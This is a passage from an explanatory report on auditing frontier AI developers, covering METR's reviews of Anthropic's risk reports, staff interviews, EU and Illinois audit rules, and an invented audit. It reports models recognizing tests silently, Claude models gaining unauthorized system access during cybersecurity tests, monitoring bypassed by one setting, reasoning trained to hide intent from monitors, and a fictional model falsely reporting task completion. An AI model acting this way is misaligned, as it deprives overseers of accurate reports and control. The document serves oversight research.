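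Auditors can't easily measure how often a model recognizes a test through conversation alone. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not always mention in its reasoning that it had recognized a test. An auditor who could read only the conversation would count some of those cases as ordinary good behavior, while one with access to the model's internals might spot them.

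## What do outside reviewers learn that AI developers' reports leave out?

Questioning a model cannot reliably show how its developers trained it, what their monitoring missed, or how fast they are building its successor. Outside reviewers have to get these facts from the developers, by reading their internal records or questioning their staff.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misalignment, AI that automates research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic bases the misalignment chapter on eight numbered claims and admits several weaknesses. For example, it says its models may have stronger covert abilities and may recognize tests more often than it believes.

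Anthropic also explains in the report how it reached its rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the older rating of "very low", but raised it to "low" because of uncertainty. Careful readers of the public version can therefore learn a good deal about Anthropic's doubts, but it is harder for them to judge whether Anthropic is doubtful enough, because some of the evidence is missing.

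Other developers publish much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their leading models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about the data and computing power they used for training. Stanford University (2025) reports that the 13 companies fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15.

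The 18-point fall exaggerates the decline. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes that the 2025 index was the first to change the original criteria and the first to score Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Still, some companies that the index had scored before fell a long way, including Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31.

A high score shows that a company has disclosed a lot, but one missing test result could matter more to an overseer than twenty disclosures about training data. The index does suggest that asking helps. For the 2024 edition, companies submitted reports on the 100 criteria, each revealing new information on an average of 16.6 of them. The researchers also let companies respond before finalizing the scores, so some of the disclosures may have come from following up.

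### What the private versions contained

METR's two reviews of the August report show how much a reviewer can learn from a fuller document. For the first, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version. They broadly agreed that the risk from misalignment was low, but attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

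The reviewers learned about the monitoring by reading. Someone with only the public version might have learned of the same examples by questioning Anthropic's staff, but would first have had to suspect that the examples existed.

METR's second review covered the chapter on automated R&D. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal wording was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

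METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too low as too high, the true figure has nearly an even chance of being above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance, but a reader of the public sentence could easily have thought the chance was close to zero.

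METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. METR had also interviewed staff by then, but its criticism of the public wording didn't depend on the interviews, because anyone who could compare the two versions would have seen the difference.

Sharing records can also help the developer find its own mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered them in August while gathering material for METR.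 Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing the transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer, so METR didn't need to ask a clever question or even read them to uncover it.

### A follow-up that corrected an answer

The best evidence for questioning comes from METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4. METR's checklist included an item on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a developer penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them, so monitors that read the reasoning would miss the problem.

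METR describes what happened when it asked about this:

1. Anthropic answered that the training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought.
2. METR asked for more detail.
3. Anthropic looked into it and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible.
4. Anthropic revised parts of its report.

METR could not have found this mistake by rereading Anthropic's first answer. The follow-up worked because it led Anthropic's staff to go back and check, which the AIs in the story experiments could not do. It also made the record more factually accurate, which no court study could show for a lawyer's answer.

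The correction mattered to METR's main disagreement with the report. METR thought Opus 4 might have misaligned aims that it acted on by something like instinct, without ever writing them down. Pressure on the chain of thought made this more plausible. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

The exchange improved Anthropic's report more than it changed METR's opinion. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

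Questioning helped less in METR's review of a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating R&D was very low. METR received a non-public supplement and answers to more than two dozen questions, but still found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) explains that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, but later tests and outside evidence changed its view.

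### Interviews with staff

In 2025, METR also planned to use interviews to check Anthropic's written answers. It asked to speak to employees who had not seen the completed checklist, so they could not simply repeat it. This resembles the police trainees' method of holding back evidence. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other employees privately.

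METR had managed only one of these interviews by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the checklist. To see how little one clean interview can establish, let m be the chance, before any interviews, that the answers misrepresent something important. Let q be the chance that any one interview would expose it. If honest answers never raise a false alarm, the chance of a misrepresentation after n clean interviews is:

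m(1 − q)ⁿ / [m(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − m]

Suppose the chance of a misrepresentation (m) is 10 percent and the chance that one interview would expose it (q) is 30 percent. One interview that exposes nothing lowers the chance of a misrepresentation to about 7 percent, and ten lower it to 0.3 percent. This assumes the interviews are independent checks. If the ten employees work on the same team and believe the same mistaken account, the last nine interviews add almost nothing. METR warned that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

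METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers, presumably so that they could object to anything false. The two safeguards conflict, because employees who have read the answers can no longer give an independent account.

Interviews played a larger part in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Brinsa, they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

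METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The scores were central to this estimate, though METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish. In METR's main analysis, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The interviews were more useful for explaining the speedup than for measuring it. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. A reviewer who had only the test scores might have attributed the whole speedup to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff did not agree among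 themselves.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Even if the polls were right, staff wouldn't produce better models 12 times faster, because they still have to wait for training runs and many of their experiments lead nowhere.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

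The table separates what METR read from what it asked in four of its reviews of Anthropic's reports.

| Subject and date of Anthropic's report | Non-public documents | Questions to Anthropic | Clearest source of a changed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, summer 2025 | Full report, an internal review, sample test data | Checklist, follow-ups, calls, one cross-check interview | A follow-up question |
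| Automated R&D, February 2026 | Supplement to the report | More than two dozen | Later tests and outside evidence |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Full report | None | Examples in the full report |
| Automated R&D, August 2026 | Full report and extensive internal data | About fifteen interviews | Figures in the full report |

METR received fuller documents every time, and those documents are enough to explain why METR criticized the public version of both chapters of the August report. These cases mainly show the value of access. Only the 2025 review contains a clear example of an answer that improved because someone followed up.

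Interviews may have contributed more than the table suggests. A reviewer can learn from a conversation which spreadsheet to open, and the published review will then cite the spreadsheet. None of these reviews compared interviews with the same number of hours spent on the documents, so they don't show how much information the interviews added.

### Why developers withhold evidence

Anthropic cut parts of its 2025 sabotage report, citing the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR had read the full text and thought the cuts were small and reasonable. But it asked Anthropic to summarize one withheld argument, about how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models, because METR's own conclusions depended on it. The final report described what kind of evidence METR had seen.

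The cuts to the November 2026 assessment were much larger. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But METR could not give details of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot see most of the reasons for this finding.

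Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to speed up. This is a serious argument, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could increase the risk that METR was there to assess. But the argument also suits a company with competitors, and an outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for competitive advantage.

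METR acknowledged in its assessment that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal." METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous about the main estimate. Another group of experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

Cotra (2026) had made a broader version of this point in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Checking a company's claims works well when the claims are precise and the methods are settled, as in financial auditing. Cotra argues that research on losing control of AI has neither, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. A reviewer's verdict is therefore a weak substitute for the evidence.

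For everyone outside the company, METR's review is itself a written report. Readers learn METR's conclusion but can't ask about the evidence behind it, because METR has agreed not to reveal that evidence.

Reviewers also have reasons to be tactful. METR said that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Financial analysts similarly soften their questions to stay on good terms with managers. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

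### What European law allows

METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Partway through the 2026 assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators two separate powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind Claude and ChatGPT. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the documents that developers must keep under the Act, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code.

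The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only when the information it requested from the developer is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

The EU AI Act gives live questioning a limited role. Before making a formal demand under Article 91 or 92, the AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Under Article 92, this dialogue can cover the developer's internal tests and safeguards. Neither article expressly allows the AI Office to choose employees and interview them, as METR did at Anthropic.

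Under the Act's 2024 text, both powers start on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. METR provides technical help to the AI Office, so the Office may benefit from some of METR's experience with voluntary reviews.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing a demand or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The possible fine gives developers a strong reason to check their answers before sending them. In 2025, Anthropic discovered that its answer about the chain of thought might be wrong, but only after METR asked for details.

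## How should an evaluation or audit combine documents and live questioning?

The Supreme Court research is more useful to AI auditors for its warnings than for its numbers.

### Which court findings carry over to AI

An auditor's questions, like a justice's, mostly reveal the auditor's doubts, so a long list of hard questions is poor evidence that a system is faulty. Lax's objection also applies, because a sound system can produce both good answers and a good verdict. A favorable verdict after a convincing interview therefore doesn't show that the interview helped. When questioning changes an auditor's mind, the new verdict may be worse than the old one.

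The size of the effects in court doesn't carry over to audits, because some differences between audits and hearings would make the effects larger and others would make them smaller. Unlike a lawyer, an AI developer's staff usually face no opponent, which leaves more for an auditor to uncover by asking questions.

Answers are also easier to check in an audit. A lawyer answers once, but an auditor can ask a model again from the same starting point, or compare the model's account of a task with the files it wrote. Answers from the developer's staff are harder to check than a model's but easier than a lawyer's, since an engineer will remember the first interview but can look up a figure or run a new test.

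But the justices are experts in the law, while an overseer may know far less than the system or the engineer, and so may ask weaker questions and miss wrong answers.

Nobody knows which of these differences matters most, so the court results don't set an upper or lower limit on how much questioning could add to an audit. But auditors can choose a procedure that makes use of checkable answers and compensates for the missing opponent and for what the auditors themselves don't know.

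### A procedure in seven steps

1. Each evaluator reads the documents and records a judgment before asking anything.
2. The evaluators put the same core questions to every system or developer, then follow up freely.
3. They hold back some facts that they can use to check the answers.
4. Each evaluator questions and scores alone, and the team confers only afterward.
5. Someone with full access to the evidence argues against the developer's claim.
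6. Each evaluator records a second judgment before conferring, and logs every change with its reason.
7. The team publishes the transcripts.

The closest published proposal is *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Outside auditors would check whether an AI company's staff understand the research that AI now does for them. The auditors would read the code and records, prepare an agenda, and then question the staff for up to about 90 minutes, as in a thesis defense.

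Auditors can't put every claim in a system card through seven steps, so they might choose the most important claims and a random sample of the rest. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, nine random audits have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, reaching the same chance takes 45 audits.

Recording a judgment before the questioning takes each evaluator less than an hour. It may not make the final verdict more accurate, but without it nobody can tell what the questioning changed. The main objection is that people tend to defend a verdict once they have written it down. Evaluators can reduce this risk by recording a probability, keeping it private, and listing what would change their minds.

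Reading first also helps evaluators plan. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that outside evaluators can use incident reports and logs to choose which systems to attack and which staff to interview. But documents can also narrow the search, as they did for the AI auditors who read old conversations and then asked fewer questions. A larger team could have one member test the model before reading anything, though it would lose that member's first judgment.

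Moderately strong evidence supports using a fixed core of questions. Structured job interviews predict performance much better than unstructured ones, although consistent scoring may explain part of the difference. Identical questions also make companies easier to compare. METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the same detailed questionnaire, and Charnock and colleagues report that the questionnaire brought out information missing from public documents.

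There is less evidence for asking follow-up questions freely. It consists mainly of METR's exchange with Anthropic about the chain of thought, and no experiment has isolated the effect. Still, relying only on a fixed list of questions would be risky because developers will learn them and rehearse their answers. Bodkin and colleagues propose giving staff little notice and letting auditors leave the agenda whenever an answer sounds rehearsed.

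Holding back facts worked very well for the police trainees, but that was one small experiment with people pretending to be suspects. The technique is also harder to use in an audit, because the developer knows which documents it handed over. The best facts to hold back therefore come from the evaluators' own tests. For example, a METR employee working inside Anthropic found that changing a single setting let an AI agent's activity bypass the company's monitoring. An evaluator who knew this could ask the staff how much activity their monitors covered before revealing the finding.

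This step could reduce trust in the auditors. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions elsewhere, and Bodkin and colleagues want audit meetings to be free of blame. Evaluators could tell the developer in advance that they will withhold some findings. They could also treat a wrong answer as a reason to check further, since the employee may not know the right one.

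The evidence for scoring separately is fairly good. Pooling independent verdicts helped in the story debates, while discussion didn't help in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. That experiment also tested weighted voting, in which some people's votes count for more than others'. With weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, but people judging alone improved by 16 points, so the voting itself may have added little.

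Discussion can also lead someone to abandon a right answer. Carro and colleagues found that in panels whose members were alike, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

No study has tested whether evaluators should also question separately. Separate sessions with a model take little extra effort. Interviewing staff three times takes three times as long and gives them practice at answering, so a team might share one interview and still score it separately.

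Adding an opponent has the best experimental support of the seven steps, because it raised accuracy in the story experiments. Khan and colleagues also found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better after debates. But none of these experiments involved an AI company defending its own safety record.

An opponent with full access is expensive and could leak secrets. Someone whose job is to attack a system will do so even when the system is sound, so evaluators should ask for a record or test result to support each accusation. This evidence would serve the same purpose as the program that checked quotations in the story experiments.

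Evaluators can use the second judgment to see how often questioning changed a verdict, and the log to see why. The reason might be a new fact, a passage the evaluator had missed, a new test, or just an impression of the person answering. Evaluators should write the reason down immediately, while they still remember it, and cite the point in the transcript where the verdict changed.

Published transcripts would let outsiders check the evaluators' reasoning, which they mostly can't do with METR's reviews. The evidence that this would help is indirect. People who read transcripts are about as good at spotting lies as people who see and hear the speaker. *Audit Cards* (2025) suggests what to publish alongside the transcripts, including who the auditors were, what access they had and how others reviewed their work.

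Publication is also the step developers are most likely to resist. It will make staff speak less freely, can reveal trade secrets, and lets the next company study the questions. A compromise is to keep a full copy in secure storage and publish an edited one. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove only sensitive information and have the evaluators state whether each cut affects the conclusions.

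### An invented audit

Suppose a company called Northgate releases a coding model called Heron. Northgate claims in the system card that Heron falsely reports finishing a task less than 0.5 percent of the time. Northgate tested Heron on 3,000 tasks, and an automatic scorer found six false reports, a rate of 0.2 percent.

Three evaluators, Ana, Ben and Chloe, read the card and the test logs separately. Each writes down the probability that the claim is true. Ben notices that 400 of the logs end without a final message from Heron, which the card doesn't mention. He records this as his main doubt and keeps it to himself.

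All three ask Northgate's engineers the same core questions, including which tasks the company left out of its count. An engineer tells Ben that the scorer checked every task. Ben asks what happens when Heron runs out of time, and the engineer isn't sure. Ben shows the engineer the 400 logs, and the engineer finds in the code that the scorer counts a missing message as an honest one. Ben decides to check the engineer's other answers about the scorer, though he doesn't conclude that the engineer lied.

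Northgate reruns the 400 tasks with more time, and the evaluators compare Heron's final messages with the files it wrote. Twenty of the messages are false, which brings the total to 26 false reports in 3,000 tasks, or about 0.9 percent. If the true rate were 0.5 percent, fewer than one in 100 such tests would produce a total that high.

The auditors have also hired a challenger to argue against the claim. She points out that the 400 tasks were the longest in the test, and that customers may give Heron more long tasks than Northgate did. Northgate replies that long tasks are rare. She asks for the usage records, which show that 30 percent of customers' tasks run past the original time limit, compared with 13 percent in the test. With the customers' mix of tasks, the rate would be:

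0.7 × (6 / 2,600) + 0.3 × (20 / 400) ≈ 1.7 percent

The evaluators score the claim again before comparing notes.

| Evaluator | Chance the claim is true, before | After | Logged reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 5% | The rerun |
| Ben | 75% | 3% | The scorer's mistake, then the rerun |
| Chloe | 85% | 10% | The rerun, and an engineer who "seemed evasive" |

When they confer, they ignore Chloe's impression of the engineer, which is weak evidence. They conclude the card's claim is wrong. Heron falsely reported that it had finished the task in about one in 115 test tasks, and probably does so in about one in 60 customer tasks.

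In the log, Ben found the gap by reading, the answer to a follow-up question explained it, and a new test settled the matter. But nobody can tell from the log what the evaluators would have found by reading for longer. If Northgate had given them the scorer's code, they might have found the same mistake after a few more hours with the documents.

### An experiment to measure added information

To measure how much questioning adds, researchers need systems whose faults they already know and evaluators they can randomly assign to four groups. Suppose every evaluator reads the documents for seven hours.

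| Group | What happens next | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | They give a verdict immediately | 67% |
| Extra reading | They read the documents for three more hours | 70% |
| Recorded questioning | They spend three hours with a transcript of someone else's questioning | 74% |
| Own questioning | They ask their own questions for three hours | 76% |

The 3-point difference between the first two groups is the value of extra time. The 6-point difference between own questioning and extra reading is the added information. It has two parts:

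(own − extra reading) = (recorded − extra reading) + (own − recorded)

Here, seeing the answers adds 4 points even for someone who didn't choose the questions, and asking the questions oneself adds another 2. To make this comparison fair, each person in the recorded group should get the transcript of a randomly chosen person who questioned the same system. Both then have the same answers, but only one chose the questions and took part in the conversation.

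To isolate the value of follow-up questions, the researchers would need a fifth group, whose members choose their own questions but must write them all down before hearing any answers.

Some of the systems should have no fault, because an auditor who suspects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If the evaluators can also question people playing the developer's staff, those people should know some things that aren't in the documents, and some of them should have a reason to hide the fault.

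The number of judgments each group needs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is none, the usual formula is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates and p̄ is their average. Detecting a rise from 70 to 80 percent takes about 294 judgments per group, and detecting a rise from 70 to 75 percent takes about 1,250, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of judgments. Detecting a 6-point gain like the one in the table would take far more people than the 80 to 92 in each of the main groups that Carro and colleagues compared.

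The formula assumes that the judgments are independent. If each person makes m judgments, and any two by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the researchers must multiply the number by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person makes ten judgments and those judgments have a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so 294 judgments become about 559, which takes 56 people per group. Reusing a few systems causes a similar problem, because the result may depend on their quirks.

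At seven to ten hours per judgment, four groups of 294 would take about 10,900 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. Detecting the 5-point rise would take about 46,000 hours. Shorter audits would reduce these totals but might not leave enough time for follow-up questions to help. Researchers could try the design on AI auditors first, though the results might not hold for people. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, people became more accurate, while weaker AI models mostly did not.

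The results would help overseers decide who needs to attend the questioning. If people given a record of someone else's questioning did as well as people who asked their own questions, one skilled questioner could serve many overseers by publishing a transcript. If people who asked their own questions did clearly better, a regulator would have reason to question developers directly rather than rely on an auditor's transcript. People who asked their own questions could also do slightly worse, as in the research on spotting lies.

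### What auditing standards ask for

Recent standards and laws include parts of this procedure. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. They recommend the lowest as a baseline for advanced AI and the next as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published a voluntary standard called AEF-1 in 2025. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has adopted it.

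Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the European Union's powers in more detail.

| Standard, law or proposal | Staff interviews | Interactive testing of the model |
|---|---|---|
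| Lowest audit level | Key staff, about governance | Limited |
| Second audit level | Staff across the company | Extensive |
| AEF-1 | Not required | Evaluators get access to the system |
| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU rules | Optional dialogue with the developer | The Commission can demand access |
| Comprehension audits | Required | Not the purpose |

Interviews at the lowest level would probably have missed Heron's fault, because they cover who is responsible for what, not how a scorer treats missing messages. At the second level, auditors also rerun some of the company's tests, which might have exposed the fault.

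Bodkin and colleagues point out that AEF-1 doesn't require access to a system's code or to the people who built it. They also discuss ISO/IEC 42001, an older international standard under which Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates. It checks whether a company has management processes, but not whether staff understand their work.

Other guidance covers only fixed questions. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, introduces international guidance on tests that use repeatable methods and score each answer without direct human judgment. Such tests could supply the fixed questions in an evaluation, but someone would still have to follow up on odd results.

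The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. They must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which could involve interviews, since financial auditors routinely question managers. But the law lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, which would make it hard to keep a log or transcript. Auditors must still describe their methods, and developers must publish the report with redactions.

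The EU rules are stronger on testing models. The European Commission can demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which would help the evaluators keep their findings secret until they want to reveal them. But a developer facing a possible fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, which is fair to the developer, and it responds in writing rather than under live questioning.

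Neither the Illinois law nor the EU regulation's rules on access requires auditors to record a judgment before they ask questions. Bodkin and colleagues have auditors write a short report if the documents persuade them that a meeting is unnecessary, explaining why. When the auditors do hold a meeting, they grade the staff only afterward, so nobody can tell what the meeting changed. Grading the staff before the meeting as well would take a few minutes, and over a few hundred audits it would show how often questioning changes a verdict. To learn how often the change is an improvement, the auditors would also need some cases with a known answer, such as models with planted faults.
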